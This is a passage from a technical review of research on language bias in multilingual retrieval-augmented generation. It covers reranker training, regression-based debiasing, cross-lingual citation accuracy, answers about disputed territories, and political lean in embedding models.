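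The oracle can also make useful evidence look more evenly spread across languages than it is. When several languages tie for the best answer, each gets an equal share of the credit. If the language model can answer a question without the retrieved text, and gets it right whatever it reads, every language is counted as useful for that question.

The average reranker score of the five chosen passages correlated only weakly with the answer's score (0.13 to 0.20). This is weaker evidence of language bias than it sounds, because the correlation compares different questions, while a reranker only has to rank the passages for one question at a time. It can do that well and still give high scores to every passage about a famous film, even when none of them contains the answer.

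In the paper's example, which is about such a film, the model was asked who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element* and named Milla Jovovich, the film's star. The right answer, Maïwenn, was in a German passage that the reranker had put 10th. Wang and colleagues describe the five passages above the cut-off as being in the query's language, but the ones they print are in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese. Most are general introductions to the film, which the reranker ranked above the passage containing the specific detail. It would probably have made the same mistake in an all-English collection.

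### Training a reranker on what helps

Wang and colleagues' remedy, LAURA, trains the reranker on passages that led to good answers. For questions outside the test set, they retrieved 100 passages, kept up to five in each language, and had four language models answer from each language's passages. They kept the passages from the language that gave the best answers, or from every language that tied for best. The four models then answered from each remaining passage alone. A passage became a positive example if the average score met a threshold of 0.8, and all the others became negative examples. The reranker learned to score the positive examples higher.

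LAURA raised the average score by 1.0 point with the BGE reranker and by about 2 points with the Qwen3 reranker. With Llama, these gains closed 7% and 13% of the gap to the oracle, respectively. The training data seems to matter, since training on the reranker's own top choices or on an ordinary multilingual search dataset brought no improvement.

The gains went mostly to languages that already scored well. Portuguese rose from 63.1 to 65.9, while Korean fell from 25.0 to 24.8. By Wang and colleagues' own p-values, eight of the 13 languages improved significantly after correcting for the number of tests. They report ten, but that count includes Russian and Thai, which are not significant after the correction.

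The pattern may arise because LAURA uses language models to judge which passages are useful. If the four models read Spanish better than Korean, a Korean passage with the answer is more likely than a Spanish one to fall below 0.8 and become a negative example. Training would then pass the models' weakness on to the reranker.

### Where the answers were recorded

Park and Lee's group later disputed its own earlier reading. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the preference for English is largely a "myth" produced by the test questions. In 73.3% of their test cases, English Wikipedia contained the page recorded as holding the answer (the "gold" page). The highest figure among the six other languages they list was 1.4%, for Japanese.

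This imbalance partly reflects how the data was made. KILT's labels point to English Wikipedia pages, and a page in another language counts only if Wikipedia links it to the English one. A Korean passage that states the answer on some other page doesn't count. Park and colleagues warn that 1% does not mean that 99% of questions are unanswerable in that language. Although the figures don't measure how knowledge is distributed across languages, they do show that any test relying on these labels rewards a search system for returning English pages.

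To remove such effects, Park and colleagues tried to predict the rank-shift score of every pair of query language and document language from facts about the pair. Whatever the prediction leaves over is their new measure, called DeLP. The prediction is a regression, a weighted sum in which the computer chooses the weights β:

score = β₀ + β₁ log(retrieved) + β₂ log(size) + β₃ log(length) + β₄ log(gold) + β₅ log(culture) + β₆ same + remainder

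| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| retrieved | The document language's share of the 50 retrieved passages, for queries in the given language |
| size | How much of the collection is in the document language |
| length | Typical passage length in that language |
| gold | Share of questions whose recorded answer page exists in that language |
| culture | Share of questions about a place or culture linked to that language, as judged by GPT-4o-mini |
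| same | 1 if the query and document languages match, otherwise 0 |

The logarithms keep very large values from dominating. Ordinary regression finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared remainders. Park and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights and so minimises Σ remainder² + λ Σ β², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This helps when the terms overlap, as they do here, because otherwise the weights can become large and erratic. Park and colleagues then added the average original score to each remainder, which puts DeLP on the same scale as the original scores.

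These are the results for Korean questions, averaged over the three embedding models.

| Document language | Rank-shift score | DeLP |
|---|---|---|
| English | 44.36 | 37.69 |
| Korean | 42.21 | 43.38 |
| Japanese | 38.22 | 43.59 |
| French | 36.84 | 34.90 |
| Spanish | 36.24 | 34.77 |
| Italian | 36.00 | 34.70 |
| Portuguese | 35.71 | 35.65 |
| Chinese | 35.44 | 41.75 |

English falls from first place to fourth. Park and colleagues conclude that the English preference "largely disappears" and that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the query's language. In their full results, however, the query's language comes first for only four of the eight query languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese). Japanese narrowly leads for Korean questions, and English still leads for French, Italian and Spanish ones.

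### How much depends on the penalty

The second half of that conclusion is hard to interpret because the regression equation already contains a term for matching languages. That term is meant to absorb any advantage that same-language pairs have, yet Park and colleagues find this advantage in the residuals.

A short calculation shows how that can happen. At the minimum, a small change in β₆ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to β₆ is zero. This gives:

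sum of the remainders for same-language pairs = λ × β₆

With no penalty (λ = 0), those remainders add up to exactly zero, so the average DeLP score for same-language pairs would equal the overall average of about 38, and the preference would disappear. In the published results, the same-language average fell only from 44.60 to 44.58, while the average for English documents with non-English queries fell from 46.4 to 39.7.

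So if the paper's calculations follow its formula, the same-language preference appears in DeLP only because the penalty stopped the regression from removing it. The paper uses one value of λ for all three embedding models but doesn't report that value. The weight β₆ would be a more natural estimate of the preference, and plotting the results for many values of λ would show how much the conclusion depends on λ.

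The term for retrieved passages raises a separate problem. A retriever that favours English will return more English passages, so their share of the results is partly an effect of that preference. Subtracting that share can remove the preference Park and colleagues want to measure. The term's correlation with the original scores was above 0.99, so little was left to find after subtracting it. Corpus size and the location of the answer pages are safer adjustments because the retriever doesn't influence them.

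A direct test varied the language of the recorded answers from all Korean to all English, which should not change a measure of true preference. The standard deviation was 3.27 for the rank-shift score and 3.02 for DeLP, so the adjustment removed only about 8% of the unwanted variation. There is a good case that MKQA exaggerates the preference for English, but a much weaker one that no such preference exists.

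### Searching in English

The dispute matters in practice because systems commonly use English pivoting, which means translating the question into English before searching. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, pivoting raised the score for Korean questions from 40.1 to 54.6 and for Thai questions from 40.7 to 60.5, but lowered it for German questions from 63.8 to 60.7. Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to the search, since the recorded answers are mostly in English, whereas many researchers had attributed it to language models being better at English. With pivoting, the share of Korean questions with a gold page among the 50 passages rose from 15.6% to 24.8%, which supports the search explanation.

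Pivoting can lose details in the original question, such as the local spelling of a name. DELTA, the system that Park and colleagues propose, combines the original question and its English translation in one long query, along with likely Wikipedia titles in both languages, alternative names and a short hint about the region. If GPT-4o-mini classifies the question as culture-specific with high confidence, DELTA repeats the original question up to three times to give it more weight.

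For a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics, searching with the plain English translation returned a passage about the country's record as a participant, and the model answered 1988. The top passage retrieved by DELTA was about Games held in Korea, and the model correctly answered 2018.

DELTA failed on the question "who is the president during the Korean War". It steered the search towards South Korea, and the model answered Syngman Rhee, the country's president at the time. The reference answer is Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. Park and colleagues treat this as adding too much local context, which is correct by the benchmark's rules. But Rhee is a sensible answer to an ambiguous question, especially one asked in Korean. MKQA's questions were originally in English, and translating them doesn't change which country's president counts as correct.

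Across seven non-English languages, DELTA averaged 62.7 with Qwen3-235B, compared with 58.8 for plain pivoting. It also beat pivoting on average with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. It lowered scores on English questions with all three models, by 6 points for Qwen3-235B, because the extra text only repeated what was already in the question.

Better retrieval doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Park and colleagues kept the retrieved passages fixed and added the English translation of the question at the answering step, the average score rose from 63.1 to 71.6. English evidently helped the language model too, as the older explanation held.

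DELTA's scores are also strangely even. With Qwen3-235B, they range from 62.4 to 63.9 across the eight languages, while scores for ordinary multilingual retrieval range from 37.5 in Chinese to 70.1 in English. Because the scoring depends so heavily on script, interpreting these results requires knowing which language the answers were in and which reference answers they were compared with. If English answers counted as correct, some of the gain would not help a Thai user who can't read English.

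### A collection without the imbalance

A cleaner way to settle the dispute is to build a collection in which neither language has more of the answers. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* did this with Arabic and English. It took 390 United Arab Emirates laws from a government website that publishes each one in both languages, and kept either the Arabic or the English version of each with equal probability. It then generated questions about the laws and chose the language of each question at random as well.

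This design also avoids the problem that language models have memorised much of Wikipedia. Without any retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-14B answered only about a quarter of the legal questions correctly. The table shows how often a passage with the answer was among the top 20 and how often the final answer was right.

| Question | Law | BGE-M3: found | BGE-M3: answered | M-E5: found | M-E5: answered |
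|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

M-E5, the multilingual-e5-large model from earlier sections, strongly favours the language of the question, whether that is English or Arabic. BGE-M3, the retriever in all three Wikipedia papers, finds English laws almost as well as Arabic ones when the question is in Arabic, but misses nearly half of the Arabic laws when the question is in English. So for this pair of languages, at least, it favours English even when there are no more answers in English than in Arabic. This bias was milder on a second collection, made up of travel advice, where English questions found 79% of the Arabic answers and 93% of the English ones.

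When the researchers restricted the search to the language that held the answer, results were nearly identical for all four combinations, so the losses came from competition between the two languages. Their remedy was to reserve ten places for each language, which gets harder with more languages. Splitting 20 places among 13 languages would leave one or two for each, and most would go to languages with nothing relevant.

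### When readers want their own language

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MLAIRE*, argue that a preference for the query's language, which has so far counted as a fault, often helps make results useful. Someone who asks a question in Thai can probably check a Thai source, but perhaps not a Finnish one. The answer may improve too. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered non-English questions more accurately, and replied in the wrong language less often, when the right passage was in the question's language than when the same passage was in English.

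Their test, from May 2026, uses collections in which every passage has translations, so all versions are equally relevant. They count how often a retriever scores the version in the query's language above all the others. They also adapt nDCG, a standard ranking score that gives more credit for relevant results near the top, so that the right passage is worth 7 points in the query's language and 3 in any other. The second result's points are divided by 1.58, the third's by 2, and so on. If a search returns a foreign version first and the version in the query's language second, it earns 3 + 7/1.58 = 7.4 points, while the reverse order earns 8.9. The search's score is its total divided by that of the better order, 7.4/8.9, or 0.83. Ordinary nDCG would give both orders a score of 1.

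Jang and colleagues tested 33 retrievers, including several released in 2026. The table shows results for some of them on a collection in 12 languages, where choosing at random would pick the query's language 8% of the time.

| Retriever | Ordinary nDCG | Prefers the query's language |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 94.4 | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5% |
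| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM | 70.6 | 23.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 23.3 | 98.8% |

With content held equal, all 33 retrievers chose the query's language more often than chance. This supports Park and colleagues' view that same-language preference is widespread, and the comparison doesn't require a regression. But the strength of the preference varies greatly, and a strong preference doesn't always mean good retrieval. BM25, for example, matches words, so it rarely finds translations. On a larger collection in 122 languages, 44% of its first results were in the right language but had the wrong content.

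Ordinary nDCG, on the other hand, penalizes a model like multilingual-e5-large because the metric counts all 12 versions of the passage as results the search should return, even though a person who can read the first one doesn't need the other 11.

These results show no special preference for English. Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the English version for only 53% of English questions, but the Greek version for 97% of Greek questions. Rerankers can show the same pattern. *LAMAR* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave several rerankers the same passage in 12 languages. The recent Jina-reranker-v3 put the Thai version first for 98% of Thai questions, but the English version first for only 27% of English questions. BGE and Qwen3, the two rerankers that Wang and colleagues studied, put the query's language first 85% and 62% of the time, respectively. Their same-language preference is therefore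 not just a result of where the answers were.

Hong and colleagues then trained a reranker, also called LAMAR, to favor the query's language more strongly. Training adds a penalty that grows when a version of a passage in another language scores higher than the version in the query's language. LAMAR ranked the query's language first 97% of the time.

LAURA aimed to make rerankers ignore language. LAMAR conflicts with that aim less than it seems to, because in its training relevant passages should rank above irrelevant ones whatever their language, and language matters only in choosing between versions with the same content. A system could follow both rules by ranking the German passage that names Maïwenn above an English one that doesn't, and an English translation of the German passage above both.

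The language preference is dangerous when it does more than choose between equivalent passages. Each law in the Arabic-English collection existed in only one language, and English questions about Arabic laws got the right answer 30% of the time with BGE-M3 instead of 68%. News is closer to that case than to a set of translations. A Russian and a Ukrainian report of the same battle may match a query equally well, and a reranker that chooses between them by language also chooses whose account the model receives.

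## Disputed territories and conflicting sources

A language model given both a Russian and a Ukrainian report of the same battle can still base its answer on only one of them. Tests of retrieval can't detect this. Researchers study it by controlling which documents enter the prompt and varying their language or claims.

### Six claims to the same islands

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents BordIRLines, a benchmark covering 251 disputed territories. The list of territories comes from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023), which compiled it from an English Wikipedia article. Each territory has a multiple-choice question in English and in the claimants' languages, for a total of 720 questions in 49 languages. For example, one question is whether Ceuta, a Spanish-ruled city on the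 African coast, belongs to Spain or Morocco.

The researchers split the Wikipedia articles on each territory and its claimants into paragraphs and used an OpenAI embedding model to find the ten closest to the question. In separate runs, they searched paragraphs in only the question's language, only English, or English and all the claimants' languages. The prompt instructed the language model to name one claimant, so it could not answer that a territory is disputed.

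Six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The table shows whose territory the islands were according to GPT-4o's output. "China" in the table means the People's Republic.

| Passages in the prompt | English | Malay | Tagalog | Vietnamese | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | China |
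| Question's language | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | China |
| English and claimants' languages | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | China |
| English only | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam |

Li and colleagues measure consistency as the share of answer pairs that name the same country. Six answers make 15 pairs. In the first row, the four "Vietnam" answers form six matching pairs and the two "China" answers form one, so consistency is 7/15, or 47%. It rises to 67% in the third row and 100% in the last.

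The last row is hardly a success, though, because several claimants each hold some of the islands, and the answer "Vietnam" omits this in all six languages.

The agreement also depended on the form of the answer. In another run with English passages only, the prompt asked for citations and an explanation. The model now answered China in English, Malay and both forms of Chinese, the Philippines in Tagalog, and Vietnam in Vietnamese, a consistency of 40%. The search returned the same neutral passage for all six questions, listing the province or district to which each government assigns the islands. In its explanation for the Vietnamese question, the model described Vietnam's claims as "well-established", while for the simplified Chinese question it stressed China's administration from Hainan.

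Across all territories, passages from several languages made answers more consistent than passages in the question's language alone.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Command-R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 78.6 | 70.6 | 66.4 |
| Question's language | 76.9 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| English and claimants' languages | 85.2 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| English only | 90.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

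All four models improved from the second row to the third, as Li and colleagues stress, but three of them answered even more consistently when given only English passages. If consistency were the only aim, the best policy for those three would be to give everyone the English account.

High consistency can also come from a model with little relevant knowledge. Llama 3 1B, the smallest model tested, had the highest consistency score in the study, 93.5, without any passages, yet its English answers matched Wikipedia's record of who controls each territory no more often than random guessing would. On Crimea, GPT-4o-mini answered "Russia" in English, Russian and Ukrainian without passages and "Ukraine" in all three with passages, so it was perfectly consistent both times.

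A second measure is more informative because it tests whether answers favour the country whose language the question is in. Without passages, GPT-4o named the controlling country 77.4% of the time when asked in that country's language and 67.7% when asked in the other claimants' languages. With passages from all the relevant languages, the gap narrowed to 78.1% versus 76.2%.

The paper says that retrieval "reliably" reduces this bias, but its full results include an exception. For Command-R 7B, the gap grew from about two points without passages to 24 points with passages from all the relevant languages.

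Li and colleagues also gave each question passages from a different language, such as Arabic passages for a Spanish question about Ceuta. With passages in the question's language, Llama 3 8B named the controlling country about 15 points more often when asked in that country's language. With the swapped passages, it named the controlling country about 6 points less often when asked in that language. The passages therefore affected this model's answers more than the language of the question did, so whoever sets the search languages strongly influences the answer.

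### Two accounts of an invented war

Real disputes have a drawback as test material because models have already been trained on text about them. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, avoided this by inventing a festival and a war. They wrote ten core facts about each, then edited them to make a second version. The two festival versions contradicted each other on some facts, and other facts appeared in only one version. Each version of the war took one side. They used GPT-4-turbo to expand the facts into news reports and stories, and Google Translate to help produce these in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They also checked that the models had no information about the invented names.

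Each prompt contained a question and both versions, which were in the same language or different ones. Sharma and colleagues tried every combination of languages with 43 questions, for a total of 5,375 prompts per model. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Aya-23, all from 2024. The researchers determined which version each answer was based on by comparing it with reference answers written from each version alone.

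On average, 42% of answers came from the documents in the question's language and 30% from those in another language. Another 9% drew on both, and 20% matched neither. These shares varied widely between types of question.

| Question | From the question's language | From another language |
|---|---|---|
| Broad summary of the festival | 57% | 25% |
| Fact on which the versions conflict | 35% | 12% |
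| Fact found in only one version | 41% | 40% |
| Choice between two conflicting facts | 29% | 28% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45% | 34% |
| Question that favours one side of the war | 43% | 36% |

When only one document contained the answer, the models used it whatever its language. The language preference also nearly disappeared when the user stated both conflicting facts and asked the model to choose between them. It was strongest when the user did not know that the documents conflicted.

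*Where's Waldo?*, from October 2026, found the same pattern in real material. It uses 12,000 questions about facts that one language edition of Wikipedia lacks or that two editions report differently. The eight models it tested generally used the other edition when the one in the question's language lacked the fact, but strongly favoured the question's language when the two editions conflicted. Extra training reduced that preference by up to 61.5%. The preference is therefore not limited to invented stories or to models from 2024.

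The 9% figure for answers that used both versions is probably too low. For the summaries and the war, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as using both only if its BERTScore was above 0.7 against each reference. As in the SemEval contest, this measure penalises even-handed answers, because only half of such an answer would match either reference. The prompt also contained only the documents and the question, with no instruction to compare sources. A developer could add one in a single sentence, but the study doesn't show how much it would help.

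Sharma and colleagues also found that when no document was in the question's language, the models favoured documents in languages with plenty of training data. The average preference score was 49% for English documents, 44% for German, 42% for Chinese, 41% for Hindi and 40% for Arabic. A nine-point gap is modest for a single answer, but it always favours the same languages. Someone asking in Arabic about a conflict between an English-speaking and a Hindi-speaking region would get the English side's account somewhat more often. Even moonshot-v1-8k, a model built for Chinese, drew 44% of its answers to Chinese questions from English documents and 42% from Chinese ones.

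### Reading a citation from the next token

Counting cited passages by language has the same weakness as counting retrieved passages by language. In BordIRLines, 55% of the passages retrieved for Korean questions were in Korean, but only 29% of the passages GPT-4o cited were. GPT-4o may have cited Korean passages less often because of their language or because they contained less information about the dispute.

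Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, kept the content fixed and changed only the language. They started with 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and each question came with a few relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, citing a document by number after every sentence. The researchers kept the 792 sentences for which at least two of three other models agreed that o3 had cited the best document and another program confirmed that the document supported the sentence.

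They then gave each model under test the question, the documents and one sentence, followed by an opening bracket. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could check which document number had the highest probability. Suppose document 2 is correct, and the model gives 0.2 to "1", 0.7 to "2" and 0.1 to "3", which counts as a correct citation. The researchers then replace document 2 with its Swahili translation and change nothing else. If the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model cites the wrong document. Citation accuracy is the share of sentences for which the correct number has the highest probability.

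| Model | English | French | Korean | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 49.7% | 30.4% |
| Aya-23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 70.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 69.2% | 67.3% |

Accuracy fell for all six models in all eight languages tested, which also included Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The average fall was about 8 points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili. Every model's accuracy fell most when the translated document was in the middle of a long prompt, where models tend to overlook documents.

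Ki and colleagues also tracked the prediction through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B. No document number was the leading prediction in the first 17 layers. Correct and incorrect numbers emerged together around layers 18 to 20, and after layer 22 the model rarely corrected a wrong one. So the model didn't first choose an English document and switch later.

Part of the fall in accuracy looks like difficulty with the other language, although the researchers attribute all of it to a preference for English. In a further test, they translated all the documents, not only the correct one. For Llama-3.3 70B and Arabic, accuracy was 85.9% with everything in English, 67.3% with only the correct document in Arabic, and 77.4% with every document in Arabic. Removing the English competitors therefore recovered about ten of the 19 lost points. With no English document left to prefer, the remaining loss more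 likely reflects trouble matching an English sentence to an Arabic text, which is unequal accuracy rather than language preference.

With questions and reports in the other eight languages, the preference mostly moved to the language of the question. The researchers compared four arrangements of languages for each of the 48 combinations of model and language. In 28 combinations, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. If the arrangement made no difference, we would expect about 12. In this arrangement, only the correct document is in the same language as the sentence that needs a citation, so a model could find it by matching languages without reading closely.

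This arrangement came first in seven of eight languages for Gemma-3 27B but in only two for Llama-3.3 70B. It did not come first in Chinese for any model.

### When relevance loses

In those experiments, every document was relevant to the question. To test whether language could outweigh relevance, Ki and colleagues used 231 English questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that answered it and one on a related subject that did not. They translated only the relevant passage.

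Citation accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations. One question was about the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia. The Korean passage gave it as 760 kilometres, but the model cited an English passage about where the river begins.

Models do sometimes cite an irrelevant English passage over a relevant one in another language, though the larger models don't do so often. Llama-3.3 70B cited the right passage 97.4% of the time when both the relevant and irrelevant passages were in English, and between 92.6% and 96.1% when the relevant one was in another language. Gemma-3 27B's worst result was 86.2%, for Spanish. The small Aya-23 8B fell from 73.6% to 56.7% when the relevant passage was in Swahili. The paper's introduction says that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents, but its abstract says "sometimes", which fits these figures better.

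Translating the irrelevant passage instead raised accuracy above the all-English level in nearly every combination. The same misleading passage lowered accuracy more in English than in another language.

These percentages come from a choice between two passages. A research report cites many sources, so errors of a few percent add up. In a more realistic test, Llama-3.3 70B used Chinese, Persian and Russian news to write reports answering English questions. When every document was translated into English, its citations fully supported 34% of the sentences that needed one. When the documents in one language were left untranslated, the share fell to 28% for Chinese, 23% for Russian and 13% for Persian. Translation is therefore a reasonable precaution with this model, although it can lose the wording that made a source worth quoting.

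### Should answers agree across languages?

Most of these studies treat a change of answer between languages as a fault. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch argue that a person who speaks several languages would probably give the same answer in each. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* similarly allows local versions of ChatGPT to change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The main reason for treating such changes as faults is that users who ask in only one language, such as Russian, can't tell that the same question in Ukrainian gets a different reply.

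Current models can come close to this standard on some questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, while a Mistral model did so on only 50%.

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, without retrieved documents. The score runs from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian side). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central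 African Republic.

Scores were closer to the Russian side in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be one cause. Models' weak skills in some languages could produce some of the same pattern. A model that handles Sango poorly would probably give middling ratings to both sets of statements, which would move the score towards zero even without propaganda. That explanation is weaker for Russian, which these models handle well.

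There are also good arguments against demanding identical answers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that health systems and expectations about treatment differ between cultures, so a different answer isn't necessarily a biased one. Communities also disagree about history and politics, and an answer that is the same in every language has to draw on someone's account. In BordIRLines, the easiest way to make answers agree was to use only English sources. A Vietnamese or Filipino reader could fairly object that this produces agreement by relying on other people's accounts.

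Google Maps adapts disputed borders to local audiences. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, users of the Russian site saw a solid border between the peninsula and the rest of Ukraine, while users in the United States saw a dotted one, according to NPR's *Google Maps Displays Crimean Border Differently In Russia, U.S*. A Google spokesperson quoted in Inc42's *Google Maps Displays Kashmir As Disputed Land Outside India* said that each local version shows that country's position and that the company doesn't endorse any side. This approach keeps a service legal in each country, but it makes the people most affected by a dispute the least likely to see that it exists.

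Google adapts its maps to a country, however, whereas a language model that adapts to the question's language may get the user's country wrong. Many Russian speakers live in Ukraine, and Spanish or Arabic speakers live in dozens of countries with different views. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) usefully distinguishes a change of language from a change of user. A model should not change its position when the same user switches languages, but if a user says that they live in Mexico, it should take that into account in every language. Medical advice can then vary with the patient's country without varying with the language of the question.

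A model can also be consistent across languages without being fair or accurate. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of the 17 models it tested took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, so equal scores are not enough to pass even this test.

For disputed territories, the better goal is to describe the disagreement the same way in every language, stating who controls the place, who claims it and on what grounds, and which claims other countries recognise. Leaving out which claims are recognised would make Russia's annexation of Crimea look as widely accepted as Ukraine's borders. Some governments will reject any such description, and writers still have to choose which grounds to include, but readers on both sides would at least learn that the other side has a claim. The BordIRLines prompt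 forbids such an answer, so a model that would have explained the dispute gets the same score as one that would have picked a side.

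## Political lean in the embedding model

An embedding model may place a question closer to one side's texts than to the other's, so a search can favour one side of a dispute even when every document is in the same language. Kim and colleagues measured how much political bias in the retrieved documents carries over into the answers, then biased an embedding model in the opposite direction to cancel it.

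### One score for documents and answers

Kim and colleagues use the same score for every part of a pipeline:

b = (1/|S|) Σ (b₁(s) − b₂(s))

S is a set of documents or answers. In the political test, b₁(s) is 1 if item s expresses a conservative view and 0 otherwise, and b₂(s) is defined the same way for liberal views. The score runs from −1 (every item is liberal) to 1 (every item is conservative), and an item that expresses both views or neither counts as zero. If six of ten documents are liberal, three are conservative and one is neither, the score is (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3.

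The test has 200 questions built from pairs of opposing statements. One question is about how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The model has to choose between a statement that an increase will raise living standards for low-income workers and one that it will lead to job losses and hurt small businesses. Neither counts as the correct answer, because people hold both positions.

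For each question, GTE-base, a small embedding model with 109 million parameters, picks the closest document from a collection of political texts, including social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. Based on GPT-4o-mini's labels, the documents GTE-base picked scored −0.43, a clear lean towards liberal views. The table shows the scores of six language models from 2024, first without a document and then with the one GTE-base picked.

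| Language model | Alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Liberal-leaning documents made the Llama and Mistral answers less liberal, because the documents were less liberal than the answers these models gave without retrieval. Gemma 9B was closer to the centre than the documents were, and retrieval moved its answers further from the centre.

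### How much of the lean passes through

Kim and colleagues describe these shifts with a linear relation:

R_b = s·E_b + L_b + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_b | Score of the answers when the model receives a retrieved document |
| E_b | Score of the retrieved documents, which the paper calls embedder bias |
| L_b | Score of the language model's answers without any document |
| s | Sensitivity, or how much the answers move when the documents' score moves by 1 |
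| ε | Whatever is left over, such as the effect of irrelevant or low-quality documents |

To check the relation, they fine-tuned GTE-base into 60 versions for the political test, chose 20 that spanned a wide range of leans, and connected each one to each language model. For every model, the answers' score rose roughly linearly as the documents became more conservative. The line also shows how far the documents must lean for the answers to score zero.

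Two reported points, the result with the original GTE-base and the point where the answers score zero, give a rough slope for each line. For Llama 405B, the slope is (0 + 0.47) / (0.04 + 0.43) = 1.0. For Llama 8B, it is (0 + 0.50) / (0.40 + 0.43) = 0.6. In this table, the first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the other two are approximate because they are calculated from these pairs of points.

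| Language model | Documents' score when answers score zero | Slope s | Answers' score with balanced documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If the documents' score moves by 0.2, the answers move by about 0.2 with Llama 405B, 0.12 with Llama 8B and 0.02 with Gemma 27B. An auditor who finds a lean in the retrieved documents can't tell how much it affects the answers without testing the language model that will use them. Checking only the answers can also miss a lean in the search, because Gemma 27B's answers would look balanced even if the search returned mostly one side.

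The last column is more surprising. Under the relation, answers based on balanced documents should score L_b + ε. Llama 405B scores −0.81 alone but about −0.04 with balanced documents, so ε must be about 0.77. Kim and colleagues call ε a noise term, but here it cancels nearly all of the model's own lean.

The prompts may explain much of this. Both request the best answer, but the prompt with a document adds "based on the CONTEXT", which in effect tells the model to set its own opinion aside. Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama 405B is more sensitive because larger models follow instructions better, and they warn that a different prompt could change the slope. So to find the offset, an auditor has to run the whole pipeline, with its real prompt, on at least two known mixes of documents, rather than test the language model alone.

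### Tilting the embedding model

The fine-tuning moved the embeddings of political questions towards conservative documents and away from liberal ones. To keep the model useful for ordinary searches, Kim and colleagues sometimes trained only its last few layers. In other versions, they blended the original parameters with the fully trained ones:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ_original + λ·θ_trained

With λ = 0.3, every parameter moves 30% of the way to its trained value. Training one version took less than two hours on a single graphics processor, far less time than retraining a large language model would take.

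The tilt made search somewhat worse. On a set of standard search tasks, a score for the top result fell from 0.526 to 0.513 for the version that balanced Llama 405B, and to 0.481 for the one that balanced Llama 8B. The second drop is almost 9%, though Kim and colleagues call the loss minimal. A method without training, which stretched the part of each question's embedding that points in the direction of the word "republican", lowered the score further, to 0.458 for Llama 405B and 0.422 for Llama 8B.

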